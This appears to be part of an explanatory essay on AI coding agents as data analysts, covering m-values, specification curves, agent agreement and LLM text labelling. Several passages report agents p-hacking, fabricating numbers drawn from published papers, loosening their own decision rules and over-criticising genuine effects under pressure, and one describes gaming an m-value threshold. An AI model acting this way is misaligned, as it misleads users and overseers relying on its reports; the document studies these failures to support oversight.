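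Human analysts' results were much harder to predict. Breznau and colleagues accounted for 107 common decisions and characteristics of the researchers, but could not explain 95.2% of the variance in the numerical results. They were trying to predict the size of each estimate, which is harder than predicting its sign. They also had far fewer cases for each decision, and human teams make many small choices that nobody records.

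### The m-value

The curve can show whether a reported result is typical of what the data would yield to other analysts. Miao and colleagues measure this with the m-value, short for multiverse value. It is the probability that a defensible analysis of the same data gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones, then

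m = 2 × min{ P(T ≤ t₀), P(T ≥ t₀) }.

The formula takes the share of analyses with results at or below the reported one and the share with results at or above it, and doubles the smaller share. The doubling accounts for the possibility that a result is unusually high or low, as in an ordinary two-sided p-value.

| | p-value | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | The analysis | The data |
| Varies | The data that chance could produce if there were no effect | The analysis that a researcher could choose |
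| A low value means | The data would be surprising if there were no effect | The result is unusual among analyses of these data |

If someone picks an analysis at random from the defensible ones, its m-value behaves like a p-value when there is no effect. An m-value below 0.05 therefore occurs 5% of the time even without selective reporting.

The m-value also misses much selective reporting. If a researcher tries 20 independent analyses and reports the highest result, the m-value is below 0.05 only if that result is among the top 2.5% of all defensible analyses. The chance of this is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. With 100 tries, it rises to 92%. The m-value is therefore better at detecting the exhaustive searches that agents can easily run than the smaller searches typical of people.

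### Estimating the m-value with agents

Nobody knows the full set of defensible analyses, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value from a sample of them. Their method, Agentic Bootstrap, resamples the analyses, whereas the bootstrap in statistics resamples the data many times to see how much a result varies.

A language model writes personas with opposing beliefs and one neutral persona. Several agents then analyse the data independently under each persona, and the system logs every model specification they fit, including the ones they discard. A reviewing agent removes specifications with serious errors, and the results of the rest form the reference distribution. The system then calculates the share of these results that lie at least as far out as the reported result, on the same side, and doubles it.

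Miao and colleagues compare results by their Z-statistics, which are estimates divided by their standard errors. A Z above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 0.05 level. Suppose a report gives a Z of 2.4, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.016. Agents with two opposed personas then produce 200 defensible analyses of the same data, 100 for each persona. Four of the 200 have a Z of 2.4 or more, and the other 196 are lower. The smaller share is 4/200 = 0.02, and the m-value is twice that, 0.04. The reported result is significant, but few other analyses would have given such a high Z.

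If the 200 analyses were independent, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.02, so the true m-value could easily be above 0.05. More analyses help, but those from the same run resemble one another, so 100 models from one agent provide much less information than one model from each of 100 agents. Miao and colleagues therefore calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole runs, of which they had 60.

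The reference distribution for the immigration question cost about $100. It can be used for every report on that question, which makes it far cheaper than recruiting dozens of human teams.

### Scoring the human analyses

Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 of the human teams. The middle 95% of the agents' Z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so a human analysis had an m-value below 0.05 if its Z fell outside this range. One team reported a Z of −12.2, which had an m-value of 0.03. This means that about 1.5% of the agents' specifications, or some 66 of the 4,392, gave a Z that low.

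If the human teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' distribution, 5% would have had m-values below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, or about 121 analyses, and it was 40% among the statistically significant ones. Significant results are more likely to be extreme whoever produces them, so the fair comparison is with the agents' significant analyses, 16.7% of which had m-values below 0.05. The human rate of 40% was 2.4 times as high.

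Miao and colleagues read this excess as consistent with substantial selective reporting, but the design of the human study makes that doubtful. Its organisers asked the teams to submit their analysis plans before running their models, and promised co-authorship to everyone who finished, regardless of the results. Most teams also reported at least 12 models, because they tested each of six survey questions with both stocks and flows. This gave the teams less room and less reason to report selectively than researchers usually have. They may still have planned their analyses with a result in mind, since they had first reproduced an earlier study on part of the data. Borjas and Breznau note that the data do not record which models the teams tried and dropped.

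Differences in standard errors could also explain some of the excess. The survey has about 152,000 respondents, but the immigration figures vary only among some 107 combinations of country and wave. Treating all the respondents as independent makes the standard error much too small and the Z-statistic much too large. A second agent looked for faults like this in the agents' analyses and repaired them. For the human analyses, the comparison used the Z-statistics that the teams had reported, and the teams had dealt with the problem in different ways. Some human results may therefore look extreme because of their standard errors rather than because of selection.

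A third possibility is that people and agents analyse data differently. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. *AI “Errors”* (2026) compared AI models with 164 human teams on another task. The AI models used a narrower range of approaches, and their results varied much less. A reference distribution that is too narrow will make ordinary human results look extreme. On the immigration data, however, *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* found that Codex used as wide a variety of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code used a wider one.

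The 897 analyses average 21 per team, so they are not independent of one another, and the habits of a few teams could account for many of the 121.

### Who decides which analyses count

An m-value depends on the chosen set of analyses and on how often each kind appears in it. In the numerical example, suppose all four high results came from agents with the same persona. An overseer who used only agents with that persona would get an m-value of 0.08 instead of 0.04. An overseer who used only the opposing agents would get an m-value of 0, because none of their results would be as high as the reported one.

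Miao and colleagues gave equal weight to the anti-immigration, pro-immigration and neutral personas. They explain that opposed personas reach analyses that a neutral agent might never try. That is a good reason to include them, but not to give each persona a third of the weight. In the human study, nearly half of the researchers strongly favoured more relaxed immigration laws, and only 7.7% favoured tougher ones. The agents also had to vary their models in every round, so how often a choice appears in the logs partly reflects that instruction rather than how many researchers would think it best.

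The reviewer also shaped the set of specifications by rejecting more than a quarter of them. Social scientists have disagreed about this step for years. Katrin Auspurg, one of the critics of the human study of bias, holds that researchers should judge robustness by a few well-justified models. Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answer that experts disagree about which models are justified, so narrowing the set too early may assume away the uncertainty that the exercise is meant to measure. They add that more than 65% of the estimates were not significant in the models Auspurg selected for one of their examples.

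The dispute about ideological bias shows how much can depend on this decision. Borjas and Breznau tested whether the teams' opinions affected their results with a specification curve of 883 models, and the effect was significant at the 0.10 level in 88.2% of them. *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a blog post on the dispute, cites a rival curve by Auspurg and Brüderl, who ran 84 models on the same teams. The effect was not significant in 81 of these, and the other three were the original authors' preferred model and two close variants.

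Miao and colleagues accept that the m-value has no meaning without a declared set of analyses. They ask anyone who reports one to state which agents, personas, prompts and review criteria produced it, and they warn that later versions of the language models may give a different number. They tested whether the choice of agent matters by rebuilding the distribution with Codex and GPT-5.4. The two sets of m-values for the human analyses had a rank correlation of 0.93 and agreed on whether the value was below 0.05 in 93% of cases.

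This agreement is good but less impressive than it looks. An m-value falls as a result moves away from the median of the agents' analyses in either direction. Two distributions with similar medians and shapes will therefore rank the reports in almost the same order, even if one is much wider than the other. As for the second figure, two methods that each flagged 13.5% of reports at random would agree about 77% of the time. If both agents flagged about 121 reports, disagreement on 7% of the 897 means that roughly a quarter of the reports flagged by one agent were not flagged by the other. Both agents also used the same personas and the same seven kinds of choice, so the comparison could not test how those affected the results.

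### Typical results can be wrong

A result with a low m-value is unusual but not necessarily wrong. Suppose a survey records missing ages as 99, and only one analyst in a hundred notices. That analyst's result may differ from all the others and get a very low m-value, even though it is the only correct one. A careful reviewer might reject the other results, but only if they notice the mistake too.

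Human reviewers may have a similar preference for conventional models. In the immigration study, researchers rated descriptions of one another's models without seeing the results, and models from teams with moderate opinions got the best ratings. Borjas and Breznau suggest that the reviewers may have favoured conventional models, and point out that an unconventional one could be closer to the truth.

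Typical analyses can also share a fault that changing the model would not fix. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, argues that the immigration data are poorly suited to the question. The hypothesis is causal, but the data come from surveys in which nobody controlled who moved where. One of the 73 human teams concluded from its preliminary checks that it could not test the hypothesis reliably, and ran no models. That may have been the soundest judgement in the study, but it cannot appear on a specification curve because the team produced no estimate.

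Engzell also objects that the task combined several hypotheses. The effect of a large foreign-born population on support for public housing may differ from the effect of recent arrivals on support for pensions, in which case the results should vary. A report on one question could get a low m-value just because most agents had studied another. An overseer can reduce this problem by fixing the outcome and the exposure before the agents start, as Miao and colleagues did in one of their checks on the gap between personas.

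A high m-value needs the same caution. Miao and colleagues call a finding a "robust signal" when its p-value is low and its m-value is not. But on the immigration question, Z values of 2.5 and −4 both lie inside the agents' 95% range, although they point in opposite directions. Both are significant (p = 0.012 and 0.00006), and neither has an m-value below 0.05. On the scale of the estimates, the range was nearly three times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis. When a range is this wide, it is more informative than the m-value of any one report.

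A dishonest user can also exploit the width of the range. If they know that an overseer will reject m-values below 0.05, they can run the same agents first, find the limits of the range and report a result just inside them. On the immigration question, a result with a Z of 2.8 and a p-value of 0.005 would pass.

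## What makes agents change their results, and what their agreement shows

A user who wants a particular result may be able to get it by asking one agent for it, without running dozens of agents and studying the range of their answers. Several experiments in 2026 tested how agents respond to such requests. Others gave many agents the same data without pressure to see how much they would agree.

### Asking for a significant result

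In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (2026), Asher, Malzahn and colleagues had the two coding agents analyse data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. The instructions combined one of two descriptions of the research with one of four levels of pressure for a significant result. The researchers ran 640 sessions across the 64 combinations of agent, study and instructions, an average of ten each.

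Balani and Panda (2026) write in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary instructions. When the instructions openly demanded a significant result, the agents refused, calling it scientific misconduct, and their estimates stayed the same. But some other instructions overcame this reluctance, and the agents then searched systematically through specifications and reported inflated effects.

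The inflation was larger in studies whose design left the analyst more freedom. Four studies are too few to establish this firmly, but the pattern is expected, because a simple randomised experiment leaves few defensible analyses to choose from, even for someone searching hard for a particular result. A design with few open choices therefore still protects an overseer when an agent stops refusing to do such a search.

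*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) describes fabrication, a cruder failure than p-hacking. Claude Code and Codex had to reproduce the results of published papers. Under neutral instructions, both agents correctly said when an analysis could not be completed. When the researchers worded the task around the expected result, both agents instead filled the gaps with plausible but wrong numbers, drawing on figures in the published paper. Fabrication should be easier to catch than p-hacking, since rerunning the agent's code will not produce the invented numbers unless the agent typed them in.

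Pressure can also make an agent too sceptical. Balani and Panda gave a language model summaries of four sets of results, paired each set with each of four instructions, and collected 30 responses per combination, 480 in all. A second AI model, given the correct interpretation, judged whether each response got the facts wrong.

| Results in the summary | Neutral | Asked for honesty | Asked to look for significance | Asked to look for flaws |
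|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| Apparent effect with another explanation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, 120 cases | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, 24 cases | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The 100% is less alarming than it looks. The right conclusion was that 24 cases were too few to show whether there was an effect. Despite the request to find one, most responses ruled it out with too much confidence.

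The 97% is a bigger problem for overseers, who might ask a second agent to attack a finding. The model cast doubt on a real and consistent effect by citing the sample size or calling the results suspiciously uniform, though it did not invent a null result. An overseer learns very little from a review that finds fault with nearly every genuine effect. The model kept to its conclusion in all 120 responses about the apparent effect that had another explanation, but the results it was given included a failed robustness check for every group of tasks, so it did not have to discover the problem itself.

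Choosing a more capable model may not make the conclusions more stable. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) distinguishes a model's ability to reach correct conclusions from how stable they are when irrelevant cues change. The models that were most accurate under neutral conditions were often the easiest to push in one direction.

### Believing a hypothesis and looking for support

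A user may also tell an agent what they believe without asking for a particular result. Bertran and colleagues compared the effect of stating a belief with that of asking outright for support, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The agents analysed the data on referees, a randomised trial of whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and American survey data on whether people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their stated ideology. Each task fixed the quantity to estimate, such as the difference in the chance of a red card, so that agents could not disagree merely because they were answering different questions.

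Of the five personas, one was neutral, one considered the hypothesis implausible and one considered it plausible. The other two looked for support for it, one within normal research practice and one more aggressively. Belief alone made only a modest difference. But in the television study, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 percentage points higher with the most confirmation-seeking persona than with the most sceptical one. In the programming trial, the difference was 66 points.

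These gaps remained even after an AI auditor read the full transcript of every run and removed runs with invented results, the wrong quantity or no measure of uncertainty. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs with the neutral persona and the two personas that only held a belief, and 53% and 57% of runs with the two that looked for support. For one of the Qwen models, it rejected more than 80% of the support-seeking runs. These rejections narrowed the gaps between personas, because agents that looked for support often overstated their findings and the auditor detected it.

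The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of Sonnet's runs, a smaller share than for any other model. Sonnet's analyses may have been better, or the auditor may have missed the kinds of errors it makes itself. The rejection rates alone cannot separate these explanations.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* made a similar comparison on how immigration affects support for social policies. It used newer models, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each agent did 20 runs with neutral instructions, 20 with a stated belief that immigration strongly reduces support, and 20 with a request to select results that fit the hypothesis.

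The stated belief had no detectable effect on the estimates. The average for both agents moved slightly in the wrong direction, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could easily be chance. The request for support raised Claude Code's supportive verdicts from 2 to 18 of 20, but Codex's only from 3 to 5.

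#### The missing decision rules

Many of Claude Code's plans included a rule for reaching a verdict, such as counting the hypothesis as supported if at least four of six coefficients are negative and significant. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* attributes the change in verdicts mainly to missing rules. Eleven of the 20 neutral plans had a rule, compared with eight when the agent was looking for support. At least ten of the 12 support-seeking plans without a rule led to a supportive verdict.

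However, this can only be part of the explanation. If 18 runs supported the hypothesis and at most 12 of those lacked a rule, then at least six of the eight runs with a rule supported it too. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule did.

The rules and their use also changed. Six of the neutral plans had strict rules that counted significant coefficients, compared with only two of the others. Ten of the neutral conclusions quoted their plan's rule, compared with two when the agent was looking for support. In one run, the agent admitted that the verdict depended on the choice of summary, then used a looser rule than the test its main analysis called for. A written rule is therefore a weak safeguard if the agent also decides how to apply it. An overseer could instead write the rule and have a simple program apply it to the estimates.

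### Why the experiments disagree about belief

These results seem to conflict with those from the agents with opposed views on immigration laws, whose reports often contradicted each other even though nobody had asked for a particular result. Several differences between the studies' designs could explain this.

| Experiment | Models fitted in each run | Beliefs compared | Result measured |
|---|---|---|---|
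| Opposed views on immigration laws | 100, as instructed | For and against, repeated in every round | The one model chosen for the report |
| Bertran and colleagues | Up to the agent | Hypothesis plausible or implausible | One verdict and its p-value |
| *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* | Up to the agent; on average 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex | One belief or none | All models in the run, and the verdict |

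The last column probably matters most. An agent that fits 53 models and reports the most favourable one does not change the average of the 53, so a study of all the models will find almost no bias, while a study of only the chosen model may find a lot. The agents with opposed views also had to produce many models, which gave them more to choose from. In addition, comparing two opposed beliefs should show a larger gap than comparing one belief with none.

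The agents themselves also differ, as the contrast between Claude Code and Codex shows. No experiment changed these features one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* had only 20 runs in each group, so it could also have missed a moderate effect of belief on the verdicts.

An agent given a neutral prompt can still be biased by the model's own expectations. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested four agents on medical data for which the right analysis was known. The right analysis adjusted for differences between people before the exposure but not for anything measured afterwards. The researchers presented the same study design as a study of either alcohol or a vaccine.

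When the right analysis showed harm, agents often reported that estimate for alcohol, but for the vaccine they more often chose a weaker estimate that adjusted for later events. In another version, the right analysis showed no effect, which matched expectations about the vaccine but not about alcohol. Three of the four agents then searched longer in the alcohol case.

Surprising results are more likely to be mistakes, so it is reasonable to check them more carefully. But an agent that stops searching as soon as it gets the expected answer, and continues when it does not, will report the expected answer too often. A user who expects the same answer may not notice this bias.

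Most of these experiments used real data, for which nobody knows the true answer, so a gap between personas shows that the instructions affected the results but not how often the agents reported something false. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes a larger experiment, with 24,542 sessions, that includes a form of null run. It used three recent randomised studies from leading economics journals and produced 34 datasets for each by shuffling which participants were labelled as treated. For one study, the treatment itself was invented. A single valid test at the 0.05 level on each of the 102 datasets should give about five significant results, so a much larger number would show the effect of the agents' choices.

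The researchers also searched the session logs for the original studies' titles and authors, and found neither. This check is useful because in pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents recalled the published findings about referees instead of analysing the data.

### 150 agents on the same stock-market data

If one agent is easy to influence, an overseer might run many under neutral instructions and trust what most of them find. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, tested how closely such agents agree. They ran 150 copies of Claude Code, 100 with Sonnet 4.6 and 50 with Opus 4.6, on more than seven billion rows of data from ten years of trading in a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Each agent estimated how six features of the market had changed between 2015 and 2024. The three rounds of work cost $1,558 for all 150 agents.

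In the first round, the agents worked alone. In the second, each received written criticism from two AI reviewers, one running Sonnet and one running Opus, and revised its report. In the third, all the agents saw the five highest-rated reports and could revise again. The table shows the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points of change per year.

| Feature of the market | Working alone | After AI review | After seeing the top five reports |
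|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 2.43 | 2.69 | 5.68 |
| Quoted spread (gap between the best buying and selling prices) | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| Realised spread (a trader's gain after the price has moved) | 5.28 | 5.56 | 3.01 |
| Trading volume | 10.69 | 10.69 | 10.69 |
| Volatility within the day | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Price impact (how far trades move the price) | 10.34 | 10.44 | 2.09 |

AI review hardly affected the range of estimates, although 42% of agents changed the name of their measure after the reviews and 44% changed an estimate by more than half a percentage point per year. Different reviewers criticised different things, so on the questions with the widest disagreement, about as many agents moved away from the median as towards it.

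The top reports had a much stronger effect. For price impact, four of the five used the same measure, and 58 of the 60 agents that had used a different one switched to it. The range fell by 80% for price impact and by 98% for the quoted spread.

This convergence does not mean that the agents had found better methods. On trading volume, 90 agents had measured the value of the shares traded and found growth of about 6% a year, while 60 had counted the shares and found a decline of nearly 5%. Both were right, because the price of the fund had risen. Of the top five reports, two used value, two used the number of shares and one used the number of trades. After seeing them, 78 of the 90 agents that had used value switched to counting shares, while 41 of the 60 that had counted shares switched to value. Only 14 of the 150 kept their original measure. Switches in opposite directions can hardly both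 be improvements, and Gao and Xiao conclude that the agents were imitating the reports without judging whether the reports' methods were better.

In two cases, imitation made the estimates more varied. For volatility, 96% of agents copied a method that only 1% had used before, which allowed for the unusual years 2020 and 2022. But with this adjustment, agents that analysed volatility directly estimated about 0.2% a year and those that used logarithms estimated 1.2%, so the two groups' estimates moved further apart. Disagreement about efficiency grew because many agents adopted a new measure but calculated it differently.

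The initial disagreement was more informative than the later agreement. The interquartile range was only 0.25 points among agents that measured volume by value and 0.11 among those that counted shares. Almost all the disagreement therefore came from one ambiguity in the question, which an overseer could resolve by saying which kind of volume they meant.

### Comparison with 164 human finance teams

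Gao and Xiao modelled their experiment on an earlier one in which 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about trading in European stock futures. *AI “Errors”* reports 158 runs in which GPT-5.2 did the same task on the same 720 million trades. Because the exchange's data are confidential, the model saw only a description of them. It wrote code for the researchers to run on their own computers and received error messages when the code failed.

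Several choices of method explain the AI runs' narrower range. Most runs estimated a trend by fitting a straight line, while human teams divided more evenly between this and other methods. Few AI runs used daily data, removed outliers or excluded the opening and closing periods of the trading day. On the more complex questions, their typical estimates differed from the human ones. This difference remained when *AI “Errors”* compared the AI estimates only with the best human work, so poor analyses by some human teams do not explain it.

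The model may have been less inclined to remove outliers because it could not see the data. But this cannot fully explain the narrow range of methods. The 150 agents in Gao and Xiao's experiment could explore their data freely, yet all of them fitted a straight line to each measure or its logarithm, and 85% did nothing about outliers. The instructions for that experiment may have encouraged straight-line fits by asking for an average change per year.

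A narrower range is not always worse. *AI “Errors”* uses "errors" only to mean departures from human practice. According to Gao and Xiao, 58% of the human teams averaged the relative changes from one period to the next. None of the 150 agents used this method, which is biased upwards when a measure fluctuates. If a value goes from 100 to 200 and back to 100, the changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% although the value has not changed overall.

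On immigration, agents had seemed at least as varied as human teams, but that depends on how one measures variety. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* also compared models in pairs, dividing the number of choices two models shared by the number that appeared in either. The median was 0.70 for two models by Codex, compared with about 0.45 for two by human teams or two by Claude Code. It was 0.55 for one model by Claude Code and one by Codex, so agents from rival companies resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams.

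### What agreement between agents is worth

Suppose a finding is as likely to be real as not, and each agent's verdict is right 80% of the time. If one agent calls the finding real, the odds that it is real rise by a factor of 0.8/0.2 = 4, or 2 bits of evidence. If ten agents judge independently and all call it real, the odds rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, or 20 bits.

Copies of one model do not judge independently. Suppose that on half of all questions they share a habit, such as a preferred measure, that leads them all to the same verdict. This shared verdict is also right 80% of the time. On the other half, they judge independently. The chance that all ten call a real finding real is then

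0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.454,

and the chance that all ten call a false one real is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ = 0.100.

The ten agents' unanimous verdict raises the odds by a factor of only 4.5, or 2.2 bits. The first agent alone provides 2 bits, so the other nine add only 0.2. Running a hundred copies would not help, because if they all agreed, they would almost certainly be following the shared habit, and the factor would be 4, the same as for a single agent.

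Averaging numerical estimates has a similar limit. If the errors of each pair of agents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n estimates is as precise as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of 150 agents' estimates is about as precise as the average of two independent ones.

The true correlation between agents' results depends on the question. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, whether an agent ran Sonnet or Opus accounted for 45% of the variation in estimates of the quoted spread, but only 2% for the realised spread. To measure market efficiency, all 50 agents running Opus used a statistic called the variance ratio, while 87 of the 100 running Sonnet used autocorrelation. An overseer who ran only Opus would have seen complete agreement on a choice that most agents running Sonnet made differently.

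These percentages understate how much the agents have in common, because they leave out habits that both models share. All 150 agents fitted a straight line, so this choice caused no variation between them. If a straight line were the wrong choice, the estimates could agree perfectly and all be wrong. An overseer can discover this kind of error only by checking the agents against something else, such as human analysts or data with a known answer.

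Using models from different companies should help, but it does not make the agents fully independent. *AI “Errors”* found that three other OpenAI models chose much the same paths as GPT-5.2. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Claude Code and Codex both differed from the human estimates in the same direction for an index combining several survey questions. They probably built the index from a more uniform set of questions than the human teams did.

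Agents may also agree because they have seen each other's work. In an early trial of Gao and Xiao's experiment, the agents were not isolated, and some read the others' reports, which were stored on the same computer. Gao and Xiao therefore put each agent in a separate container for the main experiment. An overseer who wants to count verdicts should separate the agents in the same way and record each verdict before the agents see any reviews or top-rated reports.

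## Language models that label and search collections of text

The agents in these experiments started from numbers, such as survey answers and share prices. When the evidence is text, someone first has to turn it into numbers, and language models now do much of this work. A model reads every speech, email or review and labels it, for example as "angry" or "economically right-wing". A statistical test then compares how often the label occurs in different groups of texts. Whoever sets up the model has much the same freedom as the people who chose the rabbis' names for the Genesis experiment. In both cases the choices are made before the test, and its p-value does not account for them.

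### Labelling choices as forking paths

Suppose a company wants to know whether complaints about one of its products are angrier than complaints about another. The analyst has to choose a model, write a prompt and define "angry", which may or may not include sarcasm. The analyst also chooses decoding settings, such as temperature, and whether to send the complaints one at a time or in batches. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely next word, while at higher temperatures it sometimes picks a less likely one. Three models, five prompts, two definitions, two temperatures and two batch sizes give 120 combinations, or 6.9 bits of choice, and most of them would look reasonable in a report.

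Even the number of texts a model reads at once can change a conclusion. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) asked 20 models whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews date from 2020, before AI chatbots were widely available, so people almost certainly wrote all of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attributed none of them to AI when it read them one at a time, but 13 when it read them in batches of ten.

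Accurate labels can also mislead if the errors fall mostly in one group. Suppose the company has 1,000 complaints about each of two products, and 20% of each set are angry. The model labels the first set perfectly, but in the second it mistakes 40 calm complaints for angry ones, perhaps because those customers often write in capitals. Overall, 98% of its labels are correct. Yet it labels 20% of the complaints about the first product as angry and 24% of those about the second, a difference with a p-value of 0.03. A larger corpus would make this false difference look more certain. With ten times as many complaints and the same error rates, the p-value would be about 10⁻¹¹.

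### How often the labels lead to a wrong conclusion

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often conclusions change when a model replaces human labellers. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. For each task, 18 models labelled the texts using five to seven prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test with the human labels and again with the model's labels, and counted the model's conclusion as wrong if it differed from the human one.

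| Source of labels | Finds an effect that human labels do not show | Misses an effect | Reverses an effect | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without an effect. GPT-4o missed far fewer effects than the small Llama model, but it produced false positives just as often. All 18 models had false positive rates between 25% and 33%, although the tests were supposed to limit them to 5%.

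These figures depend on treating the human result as correct. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.049 and the model's labels give 0.051, the two analyses nearly agree, but the difference counts as an error. Error rates approached 70% for results near the 0.05 threshold but stayed high for results far from it, and Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates changed little when they allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models tested are also old now, and nobody has repeated the measurement at this scale with current ones.

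A user who wants a particular answer could do much more damage by choosing a model and prompt that produce it. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 69.7%. For 68.3% of the hypotheses with a real effect, some combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

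An overseer cannot easily tell which conclusions are wrong. In one task, labels that were 93% accurate still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Wrong conclusions were no less common in tasks where human labellers agreed perfectly. Once the researchers had accounted for accuracy, using a detailed prompt or including examples made almost no difference to the risk.

### Correcting the labels with a human sample

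An analyst can have people label a random sample of the texts, then use those labels to find and correct for the model's errors. In the simplest version, the analyst adjusts the model's figure for the whole corpus by the average difference between the human and model labels in the sample. Suppose the model labels 24% of all complaints as angry. If it labels 25% of the sample as angry and people label 20%, the corrected figure is 24% − 5% = 19%. The analyst does this separately for each product, so errors that affect only one product no longer create a false difference between products.

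The correction has its own margin of error, which is small if the model and the human labellers rarely disagree. If people label 250 complaints about each product in the example with 98% accuracy, the corrected difference has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for the human labels alone. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) likewise find in *Large Language Models* that corrected estimates are often more precise than estimates from the human sample alone.

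Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways of using human labels and got less favourable results. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left the false positive rate at 30% or more. Two correction methods brought it down to about the intended level, but raised the share of real effects missed by up to 60 percentage points. Analysing 100 human labels without the model gave about 10% false positives. This is weak evidence for the method, because small samples rarely show any effect and random labels did slightly better. The evidence is stronger for using 1,000 human labels alone, which reduced the overall risk to about 20%, lower on average than any method that used a model. Many of the 37 tasks were hard for the models, which probably explains why the corrections helped less than in easier cases.

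A correction also does not stop anyone from trying 50 prompts, correcting each result and reporting the best one. Thomas and colleagues raise this objection to all such methods.

### Tools that propose hypotheses from a corpus

In all these studies, a person supplied the hypothesis. Other tools search a corpus for hypotheses, which makes them closer to Witztum's search through Genesis. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes HypotheSAEs, a tool that takes a set of texts and an outcome and proposes features of the texts that predict the outcome. For example, the texts can be speeches in the US Congress and the outcome can be the speaker's party.

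The program converts each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. It then trains a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings, without using the outcome. This small neural network has to rebuild each embedding from only a few active features out of a much larger set, which tends to produce features that each respond to one recognisable concept, such as illegal immigration.

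Next, the program fits a regression that predicts the outcome from all the features, adjusting a penalty until exactly 20 features have nonzero coefficients. For each of these, a language model compares ten texts that activate the feature strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and the program keeps the description that best separates another 200 texts.

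A feature may predict the outcome well while its description does not. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on this loss for outcomes between 0 and 1. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without the feature. The same difference for the description is at least S − δ, where

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower of the two shares of texts without the feature and without the concept).

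Precision is how often the feature is active when the described concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Suppose a feature has an S of 0.45, and its description has a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.85. Suppose also that the feature is inactive in 95% of texts and the concept is absent from 95%. Then δ is 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so the description must separate the parties by at least 0.29.

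In the final test, a language model reads every held-out text and records which of the 20 descriptions apply. A regression then tests all 20 together, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Across three collections (news headlines, restaurant reviews and congressional speeches), 45 of the 60 descriptions passed, compared with 20 to 24 for each of three other methods. For the speeches, the whole process took 18 minutes and cost $1.29.

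A pattern that passes this test may still mean less than it seems to. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, one of the best signs of a Republican speech was the procedural phrase "I ask unanimous consent". The speeches date from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled Congress and therefore ran much of its daily business. The held-out speeches come from the same Congress, so they cannot show that the pattern would disappear under a Democratic majority. An analyst who suspects such an explanation can include it in the regression that selects the features. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) develops this extension.

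The test also depends on the labels. If the labelling model is biased towards marking speeches by Democrats as critical, it will show the same bias in the held-out speeches. Holding out texts helps guard against false patterns produced by the search, but it doesn't correct for biased labels, so an overseer still needs a sample labelled by humans.

### Splitting a corpus

The threshold in HypotheSAEs corrects for 20 tests, although the program searched far more features. An example shows why this is enough. Suppose a company has 4,000 complaints, half of them from customers who later left. An agent tries 1,000 features of the text on a random half of the complaints and keeps the 20 strongest. Each feature is present in a tenth of the complaints, and none is related to leaving. By chance alone, each of the 20 will seem to change the share of customers who left by about 9 percentage points or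 more.

If the agent tested these 20 features on the same half at 0.0025, two or three would pass on average, because they are the top 20 of 1,000 and 1,000 × 0.0025 = 2.5. In the held-out half, the 20 are no better than any other features, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%. This limit holds only if the agent uses the held-out half once.

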